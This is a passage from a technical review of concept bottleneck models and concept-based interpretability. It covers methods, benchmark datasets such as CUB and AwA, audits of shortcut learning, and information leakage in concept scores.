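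Yang and colleagues also asked online workers to select, from the ten pictures that CLIP ranked highest for a phrase, those that the phrase described. On average, workers selected 14.1% of the pictures for LaBo's phrases and 22.5% for randomly chosen phrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's selection method favours specific, compound descriptions that are harder for CLIP to match to pictures. Low-resolution pictures in some datasets also made the task harder for the workers. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its concepts as largely understandable and visual. Some phrases had no visual content, including one of the three most important for the Arctic tern, which was about where the bird breeds.

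### Discovering concepts before naming them

With a list from GPT-3, no one knows in advance whether the image network can detect what is on it. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, therefore looked for directions inside CLIP first and named them afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers had recently applied to language models. It turns CLIP's vector a for an image into a much longer list of activations h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds a as a sum of learned directions. Training minimises

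‖rebuilt a − a‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few directions, so neither requires labels. The method names each direction after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to it, chosen from the 20,000 most frequent English words. The named layer then stays fixed, and a developer trains only a sparse linear classifier for each new task.

This table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers built on the same version of CLIP:

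| Method | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| Discover-then-name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Label-free | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |

Since the autoencoder learns to preserve CLIP's vector, it should lose little accuracy, whatever its directions are named. The evidence for the names comes from a user study. Participants found the pictures that activated a direction more consistent than those that activated one of CLIP's original units, and they rated the names as more accurate. Both advantages depended on how closely the direction matched a word. When the match was poor, the pictures often had no clear theme.

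The vocabulary also limits the names. Two directions received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two terms to the vocabulary, the method used them. When they removed "bridges" instead, it used "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. *Concepts from Representations* (January 2026) avoids a fixed word list by having multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, describe the extracted concepts.

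Rao and colleagues also tested whether editing the concepts could correct a known fault. They trained a model on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, then tested it on pictures of both kinds of bird on either background. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for land birds on water from 71.3% to 86.6%.

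### Millions of concepts

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed training for the target task altogether. They extracted about 20 million noun phrases from image captions on the web and filtered them down to 5 million. For each new picture, their method retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP vectors are closest to the picture's. It then looks for a small set of weights w that rebuilds the picture's vector v from the phrase vectors, which form the columns of a matrix F:

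minimise ‖v − Fw‖² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The penalty on the weights removes most near-duplicates, such as "large paw" and "big forefoot". The method then compares the rebuilt vector Fw with CLIP's vectors for the class names and picks the closest class. A user gets a list of phrases for any picture without choosing concepts in advance, but Ozdemir and colleagues found that the method is slow.

Long concept lists also mix general concepts with specific ones, such as "animal" and "dog". In an ordinary bottleneck model, removing "animal" leaves "dog" in place. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) used a vision-language model whose curved geometry gives every concept a cone-shaped region, with the cones of specific concepts inside those of general ones. Removing "animal" then also removes the concepts in its cone. The model reached 72.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with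 69.5% for label-free scoring on the same vision-language model.

### When two linear layers act as one

In March 2026, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, pointed out a structural weakness in many of these designs. In a label-free model, one matrix W_c turns the network's activations into concept scores and another, W_F, turns those into class scores. The whole calculation is

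class scores = W_F W_c z = W z

where W is the product of the two matrices. If there are enough independent concept vectors, a suitable W_F can reproduce any linear classifier on z, whatever the concepts are called. Limiting the number of weights per class removes some of this freedom, but Tapli and colleagues still got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings of letters as concepts.

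They put a non-linear step between two layers of the concept predictor so that the matrices no longer collapsed into one. Accuracy then depended on the concept list, falling by about 25 points with an irrelevant one. The change also reduced accuracy somewhat with relevant concepts. To recover it, they trained the final layer to imitate an ordinary linear classifier, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. The classifier it imitated scored 91.3%. A stronger image network made a larger difference. The concept model scored 96.1% with the best combination they tried, and the ordinary classifier scored 96.6%. They caution that label information may still leak through the concepts when the final layer learns by imitation.

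Tapli and colleagues also proposed a way to judge a concept list before training. They convert a picture's 100 highest concept scores into shares that add up to one and calculate their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is lower when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all shares are equal. On the 100 ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66, terms from Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was smaller for the birds, with 4.31 for the human-written attributes and 4.49 for the Roman law terms. High entropy is a useful warning that the vision-language model isn't responding selectively to the phrases, but low entropy doesn't establish that its responses are correct.

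### Captions as the bottleneck

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of scores with ordinary text, much as Bucher and colleagues had done in 2018. A multimodal language model writes several captions for each picture. A program deletes class names and broader terms, such as a bird's family, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from what remains. To find the concepts afterwards, the method deletes phrases from a caption, measures how far the class score falls, and groups similar phrases whose deletion had a large effect.

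The text classifier never receives the picture or its activations. Accuracy was 76.9% on the birds and 73.9% on ImageNet, but only 84.2% on 102 kinds of flower, where several earlier concept models had exceeded 94%. When Cagliyan and colleagues added the most important phrase for the correct class to captions from the hardest classes, accuracy rose 12 to 14 points. This shows that the classifier responds to the phrases, but a real user wouldn't know which class to take the phrase from.

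They call the design free of leakage by construction. That is true of the path from pixels to classifier, but the model that writes the captions may recognise a cardinal and describe a typical one, including a crest that the photograph doesn't show. Deleting the word "cardinal" from the caption wouldn't remove that information. The text classifier is also a multilayer neural network, which is harder to interpret than a sparse linear classifier.

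A language model can also perform the final step. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), an unmodified language model takes the predicted concepts and outputs the class. It beat earlier models on the bird and animal datasets, which have concept labels. On datasets without concept labels, it did worse than LaBo when LaBo was trained on the full training set.

### Concept layers for text

Text classification needs no vision-language model, because the input and the concepts are both text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted the label-free method to it. For restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, which are either positive or negative, it works as follows:

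1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, 248 in total.
2. Score each review against each concept with a sentence embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors.
3. Set negative scores to zero, along with the scores of all concepts that ChatGPT listed for the other class.
4. Train a language model and a concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. Train a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the concept layer's positive activations.

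Using an embedding model saves a great deal of computation. Asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would take over 266 million queries for the largest dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | SST2 (film reviews) | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concept model with step 3 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
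| Ordinary language model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the concept model matches the ordinary one in accuracy. But the correction uses the class label, which changes what the concept units learn. Suppose a reviewer praises a restaurant's "amazing flavours" in a positive review but calls it overpriced. The embedding model gives both concepts a high score. ChatGPT listed "overpriced" as a negative concept and the review is labelled positive, so step 3 sets that concept's score to zero. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". The gain in accuracy may come partly from better concept scores, as Sun and colleagues argue, and partly from training the units to predict the class.

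Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text, including a chatbot whose concept units detect toxic requests and let a user steer the reply. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger language model with 8 billion parameters. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), a user can trace anything the model writes to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and reported performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

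Steerling is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked positions and gradually fills them in. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes adding a concept's vector at the positions that are still masked, so that its influence fades as those positions are filled. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model also learned thousands of concepts the company hadn't trained it on, such as British spelling and broken Unicode. In June, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reported that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased training computation about a thousandfold.

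Outsiders can run Steerling-8B and test its concepts, but they can't repeat the training because Guide Labs left the training code out of the release. The software adds a small correction term to the concepts to reproduce the model's internal state more closely. Like the residual in the post-hoc models of 2022, this term can carry information that none of the concepts represent.

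## What the borrowed attribute datasets can test

Researchers evaluate most concept layers on a few image datasets with attribute labels. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the common datasets were not designed for training concept models, so it is unclear how noisy their labels are or whether their attributes are enough for the task.

Zero-shot classification and explanation use attribute labels differently. A system needs a correct description of zebras in general to recognise one without training pictures, and the test is whether it gives the right name. A researcher checking an explanation has to know whether stripes are visible in a particular photograph, and whether the "striped" score depends on them.

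### How the datasets were made

The labels for Animals with Attributes come from the 1991 norming study. ISTA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, describes them as numerical ratings. The ratings are older than the photographs, so they can only describe each kind of animal in general. ISTA notes that the successor, AwA2, combines the same ratings with new photographs.

Farhadi and colleagues created aPascal by paying crowd workers to label about 12,000 objects in an existing recognition dataset, PASCAL VOC 2008. Over 5,000 of the objects were people. They tested their detectors on a second dataset, aYahoo, which contains twelve new kinds of object. The correlation between the labels "wheel" and "metal" is 0.71 in aPascal but only 0.17 in aYahoo. When they trained ordinary detectors for these two labels on aPascal and ran them on aYahoo, the detectors' outputs still had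 a correlation of 0.56. Their feature selection lowered it to 0.28. The pair of datasets can therefore expose a detector that has learned the wrong property.

Caltech-UCSD Birds was instead made for telling apart similar kinds within one category, according to *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, the report on its first version. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues roughly doubled the number of photographs per species and added the positions of body parts. For each photograph, one crowd worker without special knowledge of birds answered questions covering 312 attributes and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Caltech warns that the test photographs may overlap with the ImageNet pictures on which many networks have already trained.

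According to Georgia Tech lecture slides, Patterson and Hays created SUN Attributes in 2012 because scenes don't fit neatly into categories the way most objects do. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with labels such as "smiling".

| Dataset | Size | Attributes | Labels apply to | Original purpose | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 30,475 photographs, 50 animals | 85 | Whole class | Recognising animals without training pictures | Zero-shot tests |
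| AwA2 | 37,322 photographs, 50 animals | 85 | Whole class | Replacing the first version | 22 of 123 concept-model papers |
| aPascal and aYahoo | About 12,000 objects of 20 kinds, plus 12 new kinds | 64 | Each object | Describing unfamiliar objects | Zero-shot tests |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs, 200 bird species | 312 | Each photograph, but usually converted to whole class | Telling similar species apart | 72 of 123 papers |
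| SUN Attributes | 14,340 photographs, 717 kinds of scene | 102 | Each photograph | Describing scenes that fit no single category | Zero-shot tests |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of faces | 40 | Each photograph | Predicting facial attributes | 21 of 123 papers |

The counts of papers are from Skirzyński and colleagues, who also judge that the three most popular datasets have no well-defined use case. Correcting a radiology model's prediction of "bone spur" could change a patient's treatment, but correcting the predicted colour of a bird's wing would rarely matter. CelebA has no separate class to predict, so Feng and colleagues, following earlier work, built both the concepts and the task from its eight most balanced attributes.

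### What people agree on

Farhadi and colleagues served as their own expert labelers and agreed with one another 84.3% of the time, an early sign of how far such labels can be trusted. Crowd workers agreed with one another 84.1% of the time and with the experts 81.4%. Paying for experts would therefore have done little to remove the disagreement, much of which probably comes from attributes such as "round" or "shiny" that have no sharp boundary.

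Their other early figure, the 74% accuracy from true attributes, depends partly on the classifier. They used naive Bayes, which treats attributes as independent, and a better classifier might have been more accurate with the same labels.

### From 312 attributes to 112

Koh and colleagues faced the same kind of noise in the bird labels. Some workers called a species' belly red, while others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. After the majority vote, they dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the 312. They acknowledged that the vote ignores hidden parts and differences by sex or age. Shin and colleagues found that majority voting generally raises performance but can make a model less fair.

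The vote also means that a network can get every concept right by recognising the species and copying its row of labels. It can score highly even if it often gets the species wrong. Suppose a network names the right species 80% of the time, about as often as Koh and colleagues' joint model, and otherwise picks a species whose row differs from the correct one in a tenth of its entries. If it copies the row for its guess, its concept accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%, compared with 96.9% for the joint model. A score at that level is therefore no evidence that a model detects attributes separately.

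The simulated corrections on birds have the same weakness. They used the species' attribute labels, so each correction also gave the model information about the species. A person looking at the photograph would sometimes have given a different answer.

### The 2026 audit of the bird benchmark

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues measured how much these problems matter. They first compared the class-level labels with the original labels for each photograph and found that the two agreed for about 82% of pairs of photograph and concept. Keeping only the answers that workers had marked as definite removed almost half the pairs but raised agreement only to 84%, so workers' uncertainty accounts for little of the mismatch. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species label marks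 as absent, for example because only a minority of the species' photographs show it. Other attributes were typical of the species but hidden in the photograph, and some workers marked parts that weren't visible.

According to the audit, a detector faithful to each photograph would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and models can score much higher only by using cues to the species. This conclusion is a little too strong. Some mismatches are workers' mistakes, which the majority vote removes, so a good detector could match the class-level labels more often than the workers did. The effect seems small, however. A standard bottleneck model trained on the per-photograph labels matched the class-level labels 84% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the class-level labels.

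### How much the concepts can explain

Saralajew and colleagues then left out the images and trained classifiers to name the species from the true per-photograph labels of the 112 concepts. The best classifier, a small neural network, was 37.5% accurate, compared with 0.5% for guessing. With class-level labels, a standard bottleneck model reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model (CEM), a 2022 design that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, reached 76.9%.

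They describe 37% as the centre of a "reference band", not a ceiling. A single worker's labels contain errors, and a yes-or-no label discards detail that a model can legitimately use, such as how curved a beak is. A model that scores 50% may therefore still be basing its predictions on concepts. But the gap between 37% and more than 70% is large enough to need explaining.

The decision may bypass the concept scores. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to name the species from each model's scores alone. With CEM's scores it reached 69.7%, about seven points below CEM's own accuracy, and the gap grew to 15 points when CEM had learned from per-photograph labels. The standard model's gap was 3.6 points. A classifier that used CEM's internal vectors recovered most or all of the difference, so the vectors held information about the species that a user reading the scores wouldn't see.

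Most of the accuracy could thus be obtained from the scores alone, which left open how information about the species got into them. Saralajew and colleagues built models that differed in how much of the picture each concept detector could use. ResNet50, a standard network, combines evidence from most or all of the picture. BagNet, a modified version, computes each feature from one small square patch, and a concept's score is the highest value it gets on any patch. The team trained every model on concepts only and again used a linear classifier to name the species from the scores.

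| Area available to a detector | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet50) | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

When the network's field of view was limited to 33-pixel patches of pictures 224 pixels wide, the scores carried about as much information about the species as the human labels do. A detector for wing colour should rarely need more than a patch of the wing, so much of the extra accuracy probably came from other parts of the bird or from the background. But small patches also cut off shapes and patterns, which is why concept accuracy fell too, and changing the network may change more than its field of view. The audit therefore presents the comparison as evidence of a mechanism, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributed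 to the accuracy.

Training on the species as well had the opposite effect. In the model with 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% by making the concept scores less accurate descriptions of the bird. Concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

A less obvious route is the size of the numbers. A standard concept score is

s = w · g(x) = ‖w‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θ

where g(x) is the network's vector for the picture, w is the vector for the concept and θ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the two match. In a standard model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and pictures with long vectors tended to activate many concepts at once. Fixing both lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the model had depended on the lengths to tell species apart.

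### Heads standing in for wings

A detector limited to small patches can still use the wrong one. Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch lay near the body part in the concept's name. They checked only concepts that the model correctly predicted were present, and counted a patch as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the part.

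| Part named in the concept | Correct patch, class-level labels (%) | Correct patch, per-photograph labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With class-level labels, the model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the best clue to a bird's species. The majority vote makes this shortcut possible. The model used it less with per-photograph labels, though tails and legs remained hard to locate, probably because they are small.

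Blurring parts of the bird gave a similar result. In the 33-pixel model with class-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. In CEM, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so reading the scores would have revealed almost nothing about why the prediction changed.

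Saralajew and colleagues recommend supplementing a model's usual results with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the concept scores and the accuracy that the human labels alone allow. They didn't test user corrections, and they examined only this dataset. Class-level labels allow the same shortcut in AwA2, but the effect may be larger or smaller there.

### Birds with one attribute changed

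A better benchmark has to separate an attribute from the species that normally has it. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, did this with artificial photographs of familiar birds, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They made them in four steps:

1. Choose 33 species that an image generator draws reliably, and 45 attributes that a vision-language model can identify.
2. Generate 500 pictures for each suitable pair of species and new attribute. The generator tends to draw an ordinary blue jay whatever crown the prompt asks for, so a second picture, of a bird that does have a yellow crown, starts from the same random noise. At each step the method averages the two pictures' updates where they are similar. It gradually loosens this link and finally discards the second picture.
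3. Keep the 50 pictures in which the vision-language model is most confident of the new attribute, and drop pairs with too few good pictures.
4. Have people check a sample, and remove unreliable attributes and pairs.

This left 32 attributes, 768 pairs and 38,400 pictures. People judged 98.9% of the labels they checked to be correct. For the same attributes in CUB, the labels for individual photographs matched the species label only 57.5% of the time. This is lower than the audit's 82%, apparently because it covers only attributes marked as present in the species label.

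Bader and colleagues tested whether models trained on CUB detected the new attribute and whether they stopped reporting the one it had replaced.

| Model | New attribute detected (%) | Old attribute rejected (%) | Concept accuracy on CUB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Independent bottleneck, per-photograph labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
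| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

They stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison can mislead, because a detector that usually answers "absent" also scores low in the first column and high in the second. Adding the two columns is more informative. A detector that ignored the picture and answered "present" at a fixed rate would total about 100. The first two models total 92 and 88, so they did no better than that, and their errors tend towards the bird's usual attributes. CEM's total of 133 suggests that it detected some of the changes.

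CEM's advantage didn't reappear in a later test. In November 2026, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues ran six kinds of bottleneck model on the same pictures in *CBM-Bench*. CEM's total was 85, and all six totals were between 82 and 92. The two groups' results for CEM may differ because of how they trained it.

Vision-language models had a similar but weaker problem. When choosing among all the options for a body part, the best model picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The models also chose the missing original attribute two to three times as often as chance. Concept layers that take their scores from such models can make the same error.

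Only 17 of SUB's attributes are among the 112 that bottleneck models usually learn, and some failures may come from the artificial look of its pictures. Generated pictures also need careful checking. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi (2026) compared generated examples of concepts with real ones and found that the generated examples can't yet simply replace the real ones.

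### Benchmarks with known rules or marked regions

Fully artificial datasets give researchers more control. FunnyBirds (2023) consists of cartoon-like birds assembled from separate parts. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) explains that specific parts determine the class, so a researcher can remove a beak or a wing and measure how much the model depended on it. But models have to be trained specially for these birds, whereas SUB can test existing models.

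The fictional robots of Skirzyński and colleagues also follow a known rule, so researchers can trace a failure to its cause. In the test with the incomplete concept list, 40% of the robots had one of the missing foot shapes. After perfect corrections, a bottleneck model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. This comparison would be impossible on CUB, because no one knows which attributes its list lacks. But the robots are less realistic, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracy on their tasks may overstate performance on real data.

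Real photographs can serve too if people mark where each concept appears. Alshami and colleagues used two such datasets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, alongside CUB. PartImageNet has only 40 part labels for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true parts reaches about 12% accuracy. Bottleneck models that pass on only yes-or-no answers reached 9% to 10%, while those that pass on graded scores or vectors reached 71% to 75%, even though both groups predicted the parts almost perfectly. Finer detail about the named parts is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so PartImageNet shows the problem more clearly than CUB does.

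They also measured what share of the evidence for a concept lay inside its marked region. With a common method for tracing evidence, the share was 26% to 40% on CUB but 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part, where smaller parts make the test harder. Another tracing method gave 53% to 68% on CUB. Such figures are better for comparing models on one dataset than for measuring in absolute terms how well a concept matches its evidence.

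Marking regions is expensive, but training may not require many marked images. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) tested a model on six datasets with marked regions. When only 5% of the training images were marked, the model's score for matching concepts to regions was 83% to 100% of its score when all of them were marked. The test images still needed complete marks.

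## Whether a unit named for a concept detects and uses that concept

A unit may respond to something other than the concept it is named for. The rest of the model may also use the unit's score for information unrelated to that concept. In the October 2026 audit of the bird benchmark, detectors for tails and wings often responded to birds' heads and still scored well. Such errors predate concept bottleneck models and have appeared in every kind of concept system since 2009.

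### Wheels and metal

In 2009, Farhadi and colleagues trained a "wheel" detector that partly learned to detect metal. To correct this, they selected image features within each class. Cars are metallic whether or not their wheels are visible, so features that respond to metal don't help to separate the two groups and are not selected. They pooled the features selected for cars, motorbikes, buses and trains, and trained a single wheel detector on them. This halved the correlation between the outputs of the wheel and metal detectors on new kinds of object, though it was still higher than the correlation between the true labels.

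This works only if the labels vary within a class. With class-level labels, every car is labeled as having wheels, so there are no cars without that label to compare. The usual bird labels are also class-level, so they make the mistake more likely and prevent this remedy.

In 2014, Dinesh Jayaraman, Fei Sha and Kristen Grauman trained detectors for related attributes, such as different colours, to share image features, while discouraging unrelated groups, such as colours and shapes, from using the same ones. This makes a shape detector less likely to rely on colour. In a separate method for zero-shot recognition that year, Jayaraman and Grauman accepted that some detectors would stay unreliable. They measured each detector's errors on separate pictures and trained decision trees to take those errors into account. This can improve the final answer, but it doesn't correct the detectors, so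 a "wheel" detector that responds to metal will continue to do so.

Farhadi and colleagues suggested judging an attribute detector by tasks it wasn't trained for but could do if it had learned the right property. They tried two such tasks, recognising the attribute on new kinds of object and locating it in the picture. Most later studies of grounding (whether a concept score depends on the evidence a person would use) use versions of these two tests.

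### How a score can carry something else

Concept bottleneck models added another way for a unit's name to mislead. Most of them pass on a "soft" score for each concept, such as a probability of 0.2, rather than a "hard" yes or no. The exact score can hold information that a yes or no doesn't.

Suppose a model has to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and its only concept is "is a 4". The data contain no fours:

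| Digit | Correct label | True concept value | Soft score for "is a 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd | 0 | 0.20 |
| 7 | Odd | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0 | Even | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Even | 0 | 0.05 |

All four true values are 0 and all four scores are below 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. Because the true values are all the same, they can't be used to predict the label better than guessing. But a label predictor that outputs "odd" whenever the score is above 0.1 gets every digit right, because the scores carry information about the label that the concept doesn't contain. This is called leakage. If a user corrects each score to 0, the model labels every digit even, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

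In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, kept equal numbers of odd and even ones, and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. The label predictor correctly classified digits as odd or even 69% of the time. The researchers had trained the concept detectors first and kept them fixed, so the detectors had never received information about odd and even.

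The probability from a "4" detector carries more information than whether a digit is a 4, because it depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Digits that look alike lie at similar distances, so the score roughly indicates where a digit sits among the others. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures varied, and position along that direction alone distinguished odd from even digits 86% of the time.

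Joint training makes leakage worse because it also trains the concept detectors to help predict the label. In another of their experiments, each example had three hidden numbers, and the label was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for only the first two numbers. When those two have the same sign, they determine the label, and when they differ, the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the true concept values allow at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% because its scores for the first two concepts also contained information about the third number.

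Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit for the missing third concept, but the unit didn't reliably learn it and sometimes carried information about the other two concepts. They also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between units. They could still predict each concept from units assigned to other concepts, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

On the knee X-rays, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models with only one of the ten concepts. For one of these concepts, a predictor given the radiologists' true value had an error of 0.80. A jointly trained model with the same single concept had an error of 0.44, almost as good as the 0.42 it reached with all ten, so its one unit carried information beyond the concept. Models with separately trained detectors had errors of 0.75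 and 0.79, much closer to the error with the true value, so joint training was the main cause of the extra information on real X-rays.

### Evidence from the wrong part of the picture

Margeloiu and colleagues also applied saliency maps to the bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. Independent training didn't prevent this, even though it keeps the label predictor from influencing the detectors. The researchers suspected that saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps alone are limited evidence.

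A more direct test is to mask the part of an image that shows a concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that Naveen Raman and colleagues did this and found that models still output values for the concept. Training with class-level labels leads to this behaviour, because the labels stay the same when a part is hidden.

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues found that little of the evidence for a concept came from its marked region. This is a fair reason to doubt that the detectors rely on the right region, but not a good basis for choosing between models, because the ranking depends on the method used to trace the evidence. When they ranked six models with three tracing methods, one method's ranking on the bird images was unrelated to the other two (a correlation of −0.03 with each).

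### Random words and random directions

Vision-language models made long concept lists easy to produce, and accuracy rose with the length of the list. Two studies in 2023 tested whether the content of the lists mattered. Karsten Roth and colleagues started with Menon and Vondrick's method, which classifies a picture by how well GPT-3's descriptions of each class fit it. They replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, and CLIP still classified pictures about as well. An Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on bottlenecks with a trained final layer, using eight datasets. When the list was long, random words performed almost the same as attributes from a language model.

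Roth's method kept the class name next to the random words, so CLIP could still recognise the class by its name. Yan's result needs a different explanation, because there the classifier had only the scores to work with. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found the same effect without any language at all. They drew random boundaries through the space of digit pictures, treated the side on which a picture fell as a "concept", and trained models to tell odd from even:

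| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values (%) | Accuracy with soft scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. The middle column also shows that hard concepts don't fully prevent leakage, because a hundred yes-or-no answers together hold a fair amount of information about the picture, even though each holds little. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2024 paper, warns that hard models can also leak through irrelevant concepts.

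Long lists work whatever they contain because of the weakness that Tapli and colleagues described in linear concept layers. Take a layer with two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless concepts:

c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂

Adding the two gives 3a₁, and subtracting twice the second from the first gives 3a₂, so the final layer can recover both activations.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended this argument in June 2026. A layer may have hundreds of activations that don't vary freely. If every activation vector a is a combination of only m basic directions, then m random concepts are generally enough. Let the columns of U be those directions and let P be the matrix of random concept vectors, so that c = Pa. The original activations are then

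a = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. Real activations fit this assumption only roughly. But on CIFAR-100, concept lists from GPT-3, a public database of statements and a labelled picture collection were only marginally more accurate than equally long lists of random directions.

High accuracy with many concepts shows that the scores together preserve the network's information, as almost any long list of scores would. High accuracy with a short list is stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues searched for a small set of useful attributes and, with only 32, came close to the accuracy that thousands gave in classifying birds. Few sets of 32 random directions would do that well, although even a short list of soft scores can leak information beyond the named concepts.

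### Nothing in the objective forbids it

By 2025 researchers had described many cases of leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traced them to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept, but no term penalises it for containing more. A single unit could even encode the entire picture and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept could be read from it.

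This also complicates how users correct these models. If the "black wings" unit outputs 2 for one black-winged bird and 7 for another, a user has no single correct value to enter for "yes". Koh and colleagues chose the 95th percentile of the training scores, which is a reasonable guess, but entering it also overwrites whatever other information the unit carried.

Almudévar and colleagues proposed a "minimal" model that adds a penalty to training. In its simplest form, the penalty is the squared distance between each unit's value and a target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two birds with black wings should then get nearly the same value on the black-wing unit, which leaves little room for other information. The model also adds random noise to each unit during training, so small differences between values become unreliable.

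The penalty competes with the rest of the objective. When Alshami and colleagues trained a minimal model on the birds, it had the highest task accuracy of six bottleneck models, at 74%. But its concept accuracy was only 72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the others. Different settings might have balanced the two better.

### Measuring leakage

Comparing concept accuracies won't reveal leakage, as the digit example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a direct measure, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. They call it the concepts-task leakage score. For concept i it is

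CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

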